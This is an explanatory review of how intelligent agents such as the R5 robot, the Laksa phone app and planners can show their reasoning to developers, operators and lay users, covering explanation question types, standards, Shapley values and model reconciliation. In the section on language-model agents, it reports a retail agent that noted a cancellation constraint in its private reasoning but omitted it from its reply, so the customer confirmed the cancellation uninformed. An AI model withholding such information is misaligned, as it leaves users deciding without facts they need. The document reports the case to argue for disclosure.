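# Presenting information about an intelligent agent to its users: relevance, abstraction and presentation

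## The agent, its users and the three design choices

An intelligent agent is a system that senses its surroundings or receives data, chooses actions and carries them out with some independence. Robots, recommender systems and language models that use tools are examples. An agent holds far more internal information than a person can read, so its designers have to decide which of it to show, how much to condense it, and in what form and when to present it. These decisions determine the agent's transparency, which is the degree to which a person can find out what the agent is doing, why, and how reliably. Researchers also use the terms explainability, intelligibility, interpretability and scrutability. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) drew on 222 papers and found that researchers often use these terms interchangeably while making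 quite different assumptions about what users want to know.

### A small robot with six drives

R5 is a cheap tracked robot that researchers at the University of Bath built around a hobbyist's circuit board. It moves around a space looking for people. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, suggest search and rescue after a building collapse, or the monitoring of commercial cold stores, as typical jobs for such a machine. R5 runs on a reactive plan: a fixed hierarchy of possible behaviours that the software checks against the sensors over and over, instead of working out a whole course of action in advance. At the top of the hierarchy are six drives, which are roughly the robot's possible goals. Each has a priority and a triggering condition. From the highest priority to the lowest, they are:

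- Sleep, which shuts the robot down for a fixed interval to save its battery. The priority of this drive starts very low and climbs until the robot has slept. It triggers only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over a sleeping robot in the middle of the floor, and never while the robot is confirming that it has found a person.
- Protect motors, which triggers when the motors draw too much current, for instance because the robot has jammed. The robot stops, signals for help and waits.
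- Look while moving, which triggers if the robot is moving and its head is not scanning for obstacles.
- Detect human, which triggers when the robot has travelled a certain distance since it last confirmed a person, has an obstacle close ahead and picks up heat that could come from a body. The robot then moves about and shows coloured lights to encourage the person to walk around in front of it, because that keeps the heat sensor active.
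- Emergency avoid, which triggers when infrared sensors at the corners pick up something very near. The robot backs off a little and turns towards the side that seems clearer.
- Roam, which triggers whenever the robot is not asleep, and steers it around obstacles at a speed that suits the space.

Only one drive is active at a time, but a higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower-priority one. The levels below the drives contain sub-plans, then fixed sequences of actions, and finally single actions such as stopping or turning through an angle.

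Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019), in *Instinct*, describe the software that runs R5. On R5's board, a plan can have up to 255 elements, and the software can report six kinds of event for each one (execution, success, failure, error, still in progress, and sensor activity). In their experiments it usually ran through the plan eight times a second, or 480 times a minute. If each pass touched only five elements and each element sent one report, an observer would face 2,400 reports a minute. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, also put the number of calls in plans of this type in the thousands per minute, and note that such events can come faster than people can tell one stimulus from the next. No one can follow that many reports, even though R5 is a very simple agent with eight kilobytes of working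 memory.

### Who is watching, and what for

Developers, the people who build or test the agent, have the strongest case for seeing the raw detail. While Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson were debugging R5's plan, the robot sometimes ran into an obstacle it should have avoided, and they could not easily reproduce the fault. They could not find the cause by watching the robot alone, but when they also watched a live log of the plan's events, they quickly saw that two drives were interacting in a way the designers had not foreseen.

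An operator is a person responsible for supervising an agent while it works, usually with training for the task. For example, the log would be useless to a rescue worker who has sent R5 into a collapsed building. She needs to know how much of the space the robot has covered and whether dust or heat is spoiling its readings. If it has stopped somewhere out of sight, she needs to know whether it is asleep and can be left alone, or is jammed and needs attention.

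An end user uses an agent, or is served by it, without having built it, and often has no technical training. For R5, this might be a cold-store worker who turns a corner and finds a small tracked vehicle shining coloured lights at him. He may well stand still to be helpful, although the robot's heat sensor works better if he moves. One sentence of explanation would fix this, but a developer might never think to provide it, because the purpose of the lights is obvious to anyone who knows the robot's plan. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft engineering standard on transparency in *IEEE P7001*. They point out that a naive user doesn't need a repair engineer's understanding of a robot, but may need explanations of behaviour that the engineer finds self-evident. The end user therefore needs more than a shortened version of what the developer gets. Their draft divides the audience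 more finely, into users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

All of these people form a mental model of the agent, a personal picture of how it works that they use to explain and predict its behaviour. They base it on whatever they have, including past experience and films, and it can be badly wrong. In a pilot study reported in *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), people who watched a video of the robot R5 suggested that it was making a 3D map, that it might be about to throw something into a bucket, and that it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. These viewers had science or engineering degrees and had seen a diagram of the robot's drives next to the video. Mistaken models can also make a working robot look broken. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham and Theodorou,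 2017) describes a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds of nurses in an American community hospital. The nurses kept asking whether the robot was meant to be doing this or whether they had done something wrong, and some of what they took for errors was correct behaviour.

Showing people more information about an agent adds to their workload, the mental effort that a task demands. An operator who is reading a display has less attention left for the building and the people in it. Theodorou and colleagues warn that a system which exposes everything to everyone all the time may become unusable. Researchers measure workload with questionnaires, physiological signs, or by giving people a second task and seeing how much worse they do at it.

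A good mental model should lead to calibrated trust, which means relying on the agent where it is dependable and not elsewhere. Theodorou and colleagues illustrate too little and too much trust with a care robot for elderly people. Patients who fear the robot may refuse to use it and miss their treatment, while patients who trust it too much may keep using it after it has broken down. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which people who received extra feedback about a system's failures learned when to rely on it. More trust is therefore not always the aim, and Wortham and Theodorou point out that people get along well with others they don't completely trust. R5's heat sensor can respond to an animal as well as a human, so a rescue worker with calibrated trust would go and look before counting a detection as a survivor.

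### What transparency should mean

Theodorou and colleagues (2017) found several definitions of transparency in the literature and thought each was too narrow.

Theodorou and colleagues start from the Principles of Robotics, rules that a group of British researchers wrote under the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of science. The fourth principle forbids designs that deceive vulnerable users and adds that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". On this reading, transparency is the absence of deception. They object that a manufacturer could satisfy the principle by putting technical documentation online. Users would then have to find, read and understand it, which some could not do.

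Other researchers tied transparency to reliability. For Dzindolet and colleagues, it meant telling users how prone a system is to error in a given context, and Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) recommended that people overseeing automated target detection have constant access to such measurements. Kim and Hinds, and also Stumpf and colleagues (2010), focused on unexpected behaviour, with the system alerting the user when it detects something abnormal. The objection is that a robot is not guaranteed to recognise its own misbehaviour, so the alert may replace one black box with another. Theodorou and colleagues concede, however, that it is often easier to detect that something has gone wrong than to diagnose it, and that many robots can register that their sensor readings are improbable without being able to work out why.

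Theodorou and colleagues object that the reliability and unexpected-behaviour definitions both cover only exceptional circumstances. People misread R5's coloured lights, for example, even though the lights are neither a fault nor a surprise to its designers. Theodorou and colleagues therefore define transparency as an "always-available mechanism" that can report a system's behaviour, reliability, senses and goals. A user should be able to request an accurate, understandable account of what the robot can do, what it is trying to do, how far it has got, what it is sensing, how dependable it is and anything unexpected that has happened. An earlier workshop version, *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2016), used "always-on" instead. The later wording fits the idea of a request better, since information can always be available without always being on the screen.

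### Relevance, abstraction, presentation

Even when a mechanism can report everything, the developer must still decide what it should report to each user. Theodorou and colleagues divide this usability problem into three questions.

A piece of internal information is relevant if it helps a given user with a given task. For example, the current in R5's motors is relevant to a developer setting the threshold at which the robot stops to protect itself, but not to the man in the cold store.

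Abstraction replaces detailed information with a coarser description. A completion bar can stand in for a list of the actions a robot is taking towards its goal. A screen can show a swarm of small robots as one entity, with averages across the machines, or show only the drives in a plan like R5's. Users may also want to see one part of a plan in full and the rest in outline, so Theodorou and colleagues recommend offering ready-made settings that users can change.

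Presentation is the form in which the chosen information reaches the user, such as a diagram, speech, text or colour. Theodorou and colleagues favour a diagram of the plan in which each element blinks when the software calls it, and they expect less technical users to follow it easily. They knew of no earlier study comparing visual and spoken forms.

The paper's main hypothesis is that the right level of abstraction depends on the user, the type of system and its purpose. Non-specialists will prefer an overview, and developers will expect the detail. A group of robots needs more condensing than a single one because there is more data to show. A military robot should display and record as much as possible because the stakes are high and its operator is a professional, whereas a robot receptionist can show a simplified picture. This is sensible, but the factors can conflict. A military swarm,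 which the paper mentions as a coming development, would need heavy condensing because it is a swarm and very little because it is military. The hypothesis includes no rule for settling such a case. Part of the answer may be to separate recording from display, since a system can store every event for a later investigation and show its operator only a few.

Theodorou and colleagues also give reasons other than overload for showing users less. A companion robot may comfort people less if they can see how it works. Hackers can also steal the data that users can inspect, and companies can use it for profiling. The researchers point out these conflicts to developers but do not resolve them.

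Nearly all of this is argued rather than tested. The three questions and the hypothesis about abstraction come from the 2016 workshop paper, which contained no experiment. By 2017 one claim had been tested, that people understand a robot better if they can watch a live diagram of its decisions. The result was positive in the video pilot with 45 people and again when 55 people watched R5 in person. But everyone who saw the diagram saw the same one, with the lower levels hidden, so neither study could show whether a different level of detail would have suited some people better. Theodorou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such a display helps users whatever their demographic background. The pilot balanced its two groups for background but compared them as wholes, without reporting separate results for programmers and non-programmers. Theodorou and colleagues end the paper by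 calling for tests of whether their beliefs "are well-founded".

The framework has nevertheless lasted. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, which has Theodorou and Wortham among its authors, defines transparency as the transfer of information that is relevant to the causes of a behaviour, at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the recipient. It also requires the information to be honest, which gets harder as explanations get simpler.

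A designer can't settle the three questions one after another, because an answer to one restricts the answers to the others. Suppose R5 comes up to a person standing against a wall. Within a couple of seconds, control may pass from Roam to Detect human, then to Emergency avoid and back again. A diagram can show these changes because all six drives stay on the screen. In ABOD3, the plan editor that Theodorou and colleagues built, elements flash when the software calls them, glow according to how often it has called them, and fade over an interval the user sets, so a viewer who glances away can still see what just happened. Speech can convey only one phrase at a time. Announcing that the robot may have found a person takes about two seconds, during which the software runs through the plan another sixteen times. A designer who chooses speech must therefore also leave out most events, name drives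 instead of single actions, and rank the changes to decide which to announce.

Leaving out detail can be worthwhile. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) made R5 say aloud which behaviour it had chosen, for use in places where a screen is impractical. Observers' understanding improved about as much as it had with the diagram. The speech would have been little help to the developers looking for the collision fault, because they needed the events that a spoken commentary has to leave out.

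## Which information each kind of user needs

R5's developers and the cold-store worker need different information because they have different questions about the robot. Researchers have therefore collected the questions people ask about agents, sorted them into types, and worked out what information would answer each type. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) start from the idea that an explanation is an answer to a question.

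### Nine questions for one agent

*Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes Laksa, a phone application that tells a person's friends, relatives and colleagues whether she is available. Laksa applies rules to six pieces of information: her location, her movement, the sound her phone's microphone picks up, her ringer setting, her calendar, and who wants to know. It infers her location, her movement and the type of sound from sensor readings, and can get them wrong. Users can ask it nine types of question.

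| Type | Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What sound is the phone picking up? | Talking |
| Why | Why does Laksa think I am in the office? | My estimated position overlaps the area I marked as the office |
| Why not | Why does it not classify this sound as talking? | Most features of the sound favour music, and only the fluctuation in pitch favours talking |
| How to | When would it show me as unavailable? | When I am in my office and it hears talking |
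| Inputs | Which details affected its reading of the sound? | 48% of the sound was relatively silent, and the pitches ran from 1,140 to 2,623 hertz |
| Outputs | What other values could the sound take? | Music or ambient noise |
| What if | What if I were in the library with the ringer on silent? | It would show me as semi-available |
| Certainty | How confident is it that my friend is listening to music? | 73% |
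| Description | What does "periods of silence" mean? | Quiet gaps in the sound, which are more common in speech than in background noise |

"Why", "why not", "how to" and "what if" questions all concern the agent's model, the rules or learned patterns that turn inputs into decisions. An earlier version of the list also had a category for control, which covered how the user can change what the agent does. In Laksa, the user would do this by adding or editing an availability rule.

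Twelve people tried the Laksa application, which ran on prerecorded sensor data, while acting out scenes on a university campus, such as cycling in a gym or looking for a book in a library. What they asked depended on what they were trying to do. When they were exploring, they tried every type of question, and some used what-if questions to check that their family could still reach them in an emergency. When they were checking on a friend, they mostly looked only at the inputs. They asked the most when something seemed wrong. In the library scene, a colleague's call rang loudly, and participants had to work out why Laksa had not shown them as unavailable. Two of them looked at the inputs and quickly saw that Laksa had placed them in their office, which was close to the library.

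A person's role does not fully determine which information is relevant. The same phone owner needs to see the agent's inputs on one occasion and the answer to a what-if question on another. A design that gives each group of users a fixed set of facts will not account for this change in needs.

Relevant information doesn't always make people think better of the agent. After participants learned that poor location sensing had caused the library call, three forgave Laksa because they saw that the problem was hard. Two others judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected indoor positioning to be as precise as satellite navigation outdoors.

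### Which answers improve understanding

Lim, Dey and Avrahami had already compared four of these types in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), an experiment with 211 participants. Participants studied examples of an agent's inputs and decisions. One group saw only the examples, while each of the other groups also received one type of explanation (why, why not, how to or what if). All participants then took a test of how well they understood the agent.

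"Why" explanations worked best, improving both people's understanding of the agent and their trust in it. "Why not" explanations also helped, but produced a weaker understanding. "How to" and "what if" explanations added little to either.

The Laksa sessions suggest that how-to and what-if answers did poorly because they leave more work to the user. One participant changed three conditions in a what-if question but overlooked that her calendar still showed her at work, so the answer surprised her. Another, in the library scene, asked how she could become semi-available, saw the library among the conditions, and took this to mean that Laksa had located her correctly. A why-not answer would have shown her which condition had failed. Still, several people preferred to compare how-to answers with the current inputs by hand, and one complained that the why-not answers contained too many negatives.

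What-if answers are worth keeping despite the 2009 result. A test of how well people understand an agent favours explanations that state its reasoning outright, but people also use agents to plan. One designer whom Liao and colleagues interviewed expected supply-chain managers to find what-if answers useful, because they could adjust a recommendation and see the effect on cost.

### What people ask at work

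Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 people at IBM, most of them designers, about the AI products they worked on and the questions users asked. They had prepared a question bank with nine categories, choosing mainly questions that existing explanation algorithms could answer. Four of the categories, why, why not, how and what if, are also in Lim and Dey's list. The other five cover the agent's training data, its output, its performance and two narrower forms of what if: what would have to change for the agent to give a different answer, and how much could change without altering the answer.

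The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product. The remaining 24 included questions about how the agent changes over time, what its terms mean, and what happened to other people who used it.

Why and why-not questions came up for every product, and the interviewees often ranked them highest. Users typically asked them after a surprise, so "why this?" meant "why not what I expected?" Many of the available methods could answer only the literal question. For instance, software that highlights the words behind a text classifier's decision does not explain why the classifier made an error.

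The interviewees surprised the researchers by repeatedly ranking performance last, especially for users without a background in AI. They doubted that an accuracy figure would change what anyone did, because users wanted to know whether the agent was good enough for their own purpose and couldn't judge that from a percentage.

A more practical test of relevance, also from the interviews, is whether the information affects what the user does next. A designer of a supply-chain tool explained that users need to know why the system predicts a late delivery, because the reason determines their response. They can do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. A designer of a tool for doctors argued against starting with how the system reached a treatment recommendation, because doctors already know how to choose treatments. The tool instead showed them statements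 from medical papers that matched the patient, the evidence they would have looked for themselves.

These are second-hand reports from one company, about products that mostly support professional decisions, and designers may not know everything their users want to know. The researchers responded with *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that a product team first ask users for their questions and only then look for algorithms that can answer them. They tried the process with a team whose system predicts adverse events in healthcare. They argue that guidelines based on user roles are often too coarse, because questions also vary with a person's motivation, the decision at hand and the stage of use.

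### Questions for robots and language-model agents

Robots and language-model agents act over many steps, so people have more to ask about than a single prediction. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) classifies the difficulties people had with commercial AI agents. Some users wanted links to sources they could check, and some wondered whether the agent was making things up. Others could not tell whether a task was complete or where to find the result. Still others knew that something had gone wrong but not what. These users need to know the state of the work and whether they can trust it, and even a perfect account of the agent's reasoning might not include that information.

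A language model can now answer users' questions about a robot by searching the robot's logs and summarising what it finds. Developers still have to choose in advance what the robot records because, as *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) points out, the model can answer only from the information available to it. The paper offers a dataset of user questions partly to help developers make this choice.

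Users also can't ask about something they have no reason to suspect. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a retail task in which a customer wanted to return some items and cancel others. One version of the agent mentioned a constraint on cancelling, and the customer decided to go ahead only with the return. Another version, which had to write private reasoning before acting, recorded the relevant context there but left the constraint out of its reply. It asked for a reason for the cancellation, and the customer confirmed. The paper uses the term information disclosure for telling users what they probably don't know but need before their next decision, without waiting for them to ask. Designers therefore need to consider the user's upcoming decisions as well as the questions in a question bank.

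### Eight office workers and a coloured display

Inputs are the hardest type of information to judge for lay users, because an agent has many of them and they are often technical. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) studied this for six weeks in a university's human resources department. They put colour screens outside four managers' offices. Each screen showed an estimate of whether the manager could be interrupted, from red (no) through yellow (uncertain) to green (yes).

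To build the system, the researchers asked each manager how interruptible he or she was once an hour during a three-month training period. Software then searched keyboard and mouse activity, open windows, nearby wireless access points and sound for patterns that matched the answers. It could not detect whether the door was open or the manager was in the room.

Nine people who reported to these managers joined the study, and one left after two weeks. None knew anything about programming or machine learning. The remaining eight formed two groups of four in separate buildings. One group saw only the colours, while the other also saw up to three features that contributed most to the current estimate, each with an icon and a plain label such as "talking detected". The researchers interviewed everyone once before the screens went up and four times after, about a week apart. In the later interviews,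 they asked which sensors people thought the system used, how important each was, and how the system combined them.

The features made no significant difference to understanding. Across both groups, people correctly named 2.1 sensors on average in the first week and 2.0 in the last. They discarded wrong guesses over time, so a larger share of each person's list was correct by the end, but they did this by watching the system and thinking about what was plausible. For example, one person ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother". When people in the features group learned of a new sensor from the screen, they had nearly always stopped mentioning it by the following week, except in the case of sound.

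Their overall picture of the system barely changed either. Two people thought it followed a simple list of rules, and two thought it recognised activities and ranked them by importance. Three believed it compared current activity with past patterns or averages, which was closest to the truth, and two of those three had seen only the colours. The eighth person, who did see the features, was convinced that the manager controlled the screen by hand. This person thought the features were the manager's justification for the colour, and assumed that when the colour was wrong, the manager had forgotten to press the key.

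The screen also showed only part of the model. The software had learned some patterns that were hard to interpret, so the researchers showed only features they considered both important and understandable. For one manager, predictions from these features alone were 86.5% accurate, compared with 98.2% for the full model, or about 22 wrong estimates in 163 instead of 3. For another manager, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.0%, and for the other two it did not change.

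The study is weak evidence for a rule that lay users should not see sensor data. With four people in each group, only a very large benefit could have reached statistical significance. The groups also worked for different managers, whose estimates came from different models. The features group did not see raw sensor data, because the researchers had turned the readings into everyday phrases. The interviews measured what people remembered about the system, not whether "talking detected" helped someone at the door decide not to knock. People may have had little reason to remember much, since they reported relying on the display in only nine of the 43 surveys completed at the doors.

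Tullio and colleagues suggest that the features were too low-level to correct a mistaken picture of the system. The screens did not show how the features related to one another or to the training period. If they are right, people needed an explanation of how the system worked in addition to the features. Users often complained that the system couldn't tell whether the manager was in, so a plain statement of this limit might also have helped them.

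The Laksa study partly supports both sides. Most participants paid attention to only one to three features of a sound or movement, and several found the details too technical. One woman who kept asking about a friend felt she was learning less and less about him. But an input, the wrong location, exposed the fault in the library. Lay users can evidently use what an agent has sensed when it is described in familiar terms and they have a reason to check it. The door displays do show, however, that a list of inputs alone is a poor way to teach people how an agent works.

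### Reasons to withhold relevant information

There can be reasons not to show a user relevant information. The most common is probably someone else's privacy. Some of the managers did not want their photographs on the door screens, and a screen showing that someone is talking in an office reveals something about the person inside to every passer-by. The conflict is clearer in Laksa, where an explanation helps the caller but reveals facts about someone else. In one scene, participants deciding whether to call a fictional friend used the inputs to guess what he was doing. One saw that the phone was lying flat and supposed that he was asleep or eating.

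Security can also be a reason to withhold information. A spam filter that showed every sender which words had blocked a message would help spammers avoid those words. The same information would be useful to an honest sender whose message had disappeared, but the filter can't easily distinguish honest senders from spammers.

Companies also have commercial reasons to limit explanations. Designers interviewed by Liao and colleagues had to protect proprietary data and avoid legal or marketing problems. Doctors did not want explanations to interrupt their work. Some designers also worried that an explanation would put users off if it revealed reasoning that the users considered wrong, oversimplified or outdated. That last reason is suspect, because users ought to know if an agent's reasoning really is outdated.

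Companion robots are the hardest case. Wortham and Theodorou suggest that people feel companionship partly because they believe the robot has some reason to value them and has purposes of its own. Someone who understood how the robot works might stop believing this and get less comfort from it. An agent that openly existed only to provide companionship might not seem a worthy companion.

The reply is that comfort that depends on a false belief may amount to deception, and the Principles of Robotics forbid designs that deceive vulnerable users. Withholding the information to keep the robot useful would then maintain a prohibited deception. Wortham and Theodorou also doubt that the comfort always depends on a false belief. People know that a television has no mind, but having one on can still feel like company. They proposed to build robots that are both transparent and emotionally engaging,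 but had not yet shown by experiment that this was possible.

A similar worry has come up with language models. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) examines whether users want to see system prompts, the instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation begins. Learning about a designed persona "might break the illusion of interaction", but it could also let users check whether the persona suits their situation. Someone who knows that there is a persona and prefers not to read about it is not being deceived. However, only people who know that the information exists can make that choice, and a confused patient with a companion robot may not know. Making the details available on request therefore answers the objection for some users but not for the most vulnerable ones.

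### What a standard and a law require

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues described became IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It rates a system's transparency separately for each group of people, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5.

For users, level 1 in the draft calls for accessible documentation with examples of how the system should behave, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, users can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 provides a continuous explanation that adapts to the user. The scale ranks answers to "what if" questions above answers to "why" questions, although "why" answers improved understanding more in the 2009 experiment. A continuous explanation could also add considerably to the user's workload, so a higher level is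 not necessarily a better design.

The other groups need different material:

- Bystanders and the wider public need to be able to recognise the system as a machine and find out what data it collects about them.
- Safety certifiers need an account of how the system works, along with evidence that its developers have tested and verified it.
- Accident investigators need a record of what the system sensed and did before the accident, and at higher levels of what it decided and why.
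- Lawyers and expert witnesses need the investigators' evidence, and also records of how the developer managed the system's design and risks.

The EU's AI Act has binding rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation or person using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, when it could create risks, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to interpret its logs. Much of this is the performance information that Liao and colleagues' interviewees ranked last. Deployers need it to decide where the system is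 safe to use, even if users don't ask for it.

Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system while it is running. To the extent appropriate, they must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limitations, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
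- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The article sets out what overseers must be able to do and leaves the design of the display to the provider. Researchers have studied how much information an operator needs to do these things, using displays with different levels of detail.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, at least for systems classed as high-risk by their purpose, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

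Many robots will come under different rules because the same amendment moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

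## Methods that select facts and moments to show

The full answer to a user's question is usually too long to show, even when designers know what the user is asking. Several families of algorithms select the facts or moments to include.

People also have to choose what to include when they explain things to each other. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019) reviews research on how they do this. Miller found that people rarely give or expect the complete cause of an event. They select a few causes, based on what they think the listener believes. Explanations are also contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened instead of the expected alternative, which Miller calls the foil. This matches Liao and colleagues' report that "why this?" usually means "why not what I expected?"

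The foil makes selection easier. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) points out that a contrastive answer only needs the differences between two cases, so the explainer doesn't have to know every cause. Suppose someone asks why R5 backed away instead of driving on. Both actions need a charged battery, so the answer can leave the battery out and mention only the obstacle. Philosophers disagree about whether all causal explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts it and thinks older theories can handle contrast anyway. Either way, the foil helps a designer choose what to show on a small screen.

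### Ranking features by their contribution

The simplest approach scores each input, or feature, by how much it contributed to one decision, and shows the few with the highest scores. The door displays that Tullio and colleagues tested worked roughly like this. Many current systems use Shapley values as the scores. These come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average one.

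Suppose an agent predicts late deliveries. On average it gives an order a 20% chance of being late, but it gives 80% to one order with a storm on its route and a backlog at the supplier. Given only the storm, the prediction would rise by 30 points, and given only the backlog, by 20. Together they raise it by 60, because each worsens the effect of the other.

The credit for each feature therefore depends on which one the calculation adds first. If the storm comes first, it gets 30 points and the backlog gets the other 30. If the backlog comes first, it gets 20 and the storm gets 40. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, which is 35 for the storm and 25 for the backlog, so a display with room for one reason would show the storm.

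With n features, the general formula, as *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) gives it, is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that excludes feature i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the difference between the agent's prediction given only the features in S and its average prediction. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

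The method is popular partly because it guarantees four properties listed in *Explaining the "Why"* (2026): the scores add up to the total, a feature that contributes nothing gets zero, two features that contribute equally get equal scores, and a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. It is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies all four.

The rule about equal scores causes trouble when two features carry the same information. Suppose the company adds a second weather feed that always agrees with the first. Knowing either feed is now as good as knowing both, so whichever comes second in an order gets nothing. The storm's credit splits between them:

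| Feature | Score with one weather feed | Score with two identical feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, first feed | 35 | 16.7 |
| Storm, second feed | not present | 16.7 |
| Supplier backlog | 25 | 26.7 |

The prediction is still 80% and the storm matters as much as before, but the display now shows the backlog as the main reason. Duplicates can also push other reasons off the display. If the storm had added 50 points and the backlog 20, with no interaction, each storm feed would have scored 25, and a two-line display would have shown the storm twice and left out the backlog.

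Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) notes that features are correlated in most realistic datasets, and *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes the same dilution among correlated features. An important feature loses credit to the features correlated with it, so a less important feature with no such correlations can rank above it. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) shows that Shapley values can rank the less influential feature first even when there are only two, and that this happens in more cases as their correlation rises.

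One remedy is to treat both feeds as a single "weather" feature, which restores the scores of 35 and 25. But someone then has to decide which features to group. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues against this dependence on the modeller, whose choice of what counts as a separate feature can change the explanation of an unchanged prediction. It also discusses a proposal to use causal knowledge, which would give a fully redundant feature a score of zero. The proposal requires giving up the rule about equal scores.

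The result also depends on how the calculation hides a feature from the agent. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares Shapley value methods that do this differently, for example by retraining the model without the feature or by averaging over its possible values. The delivery example assumes that the agent can infer a missing feed from the other one. If the calculation instead replaced each feed separately with unrelated values, and the model read only the first feed, the second would score zero and the storm would keep its 35 points. However, the calculation would then include impossible cases in which one feed reports a storm and the other a clear sky.

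Shapley values use the average prediction as their foil, but the user may have a different one in mind. A manager might be surprised by the 80% because last week's order went through an equally bad storm and arrived on time. The two orders differ in the backlog, so the explanation she needs is the backlog, even though the storm has the higher score. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should reflect the decision-maker's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in that reasoning. The paper also distinguishes contrastive explanations, which compare two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which describe a small change in the inputs that would lead to a different outcome. The two kinds are harder to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, as with a delivery that is late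 or on time.

### Correcting the user's picture of a plan

Model reconciliation starts from what the user already believes, which a feature ranking does not take into account. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues developed it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) for planners, which work out a whole course of action before they begin. A planner's model consists of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with the cost, requirements and effects of each action. The system also keeps an estimate of the user's version of this model. The lowest-cost plan in the system's model may look wasteful or impossible in the user's.

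Call the robot's model R, the user's model U and the robot's plan π. Let cost(π, M) be what the plan costs in a model M, counting it as infinite if the plan would fail there, and let best(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in M. Then:

- The robot has chosen an optimal plan by its own lights: cost(π, R) = best(R).
- The plan puzzles the user: cost(π, U) > best(U).
- An explanation E is a set of corrections to U, each of which brings it into line with R.
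- The explanation succeeds if cost(π, U + E) = best(U + E), so that the plan is optimal in the corrected model too.

The smallest explanation is the successful one with the fewest corrections.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which can topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. It has to carry a block to another place, and plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. The user does not know three facts:

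- A: driving requires a tucked arm.
- B: driving requires a lowered torso.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

If every action costs the same, the robot's plan looks different depending on which of these facts the user has learned.

| Facts the user knows | Cheapest plan in the user's model | How the robot's plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, drive, put down | One step too long |
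| A | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down | Optimal |
| A and B | Pick up, tuck, lower torso, drive, put down | Impossible, because the torso is still raised |
| B and C | Pick up, tuck or lower torso, drive, put down | Optimal, but tied with another plan |
| A and C | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down | Optimal |
| A, B and C | Pick up, tuck, drive, put down | Optimal |

The smallest explanation is fact A. However, if the user later learns B as well, the plan stops making sense again, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm takes care of the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, called monotonic, after which the plan remains optimal in the user's model whichever further facts she learns from the robot's model. In the paper's example, the monotonic explanation is B and C, which still leaves out one fact.

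A and C would also meet the condition, and seem better. With B and C, a user could still ask why the robot tucked its arm instead of lowering its torso. The formal test only requires the robot's plan to be optimal, so it allows ties with other plans. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value formally equivalent explanations differently, so minimum size is not enough to choose between them.

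To find the smallest explanation, the program starts from the user's model and tries single corrections, then larger sets, until the plan becomes optimal. To find a monotonic one, it starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts it can leave out, in any combination, while the plan stays optimal. Either search can be slow, because ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations and each test may require solving a planning problem. On one stacking problem, the time to find the smallest explanation grew from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten.

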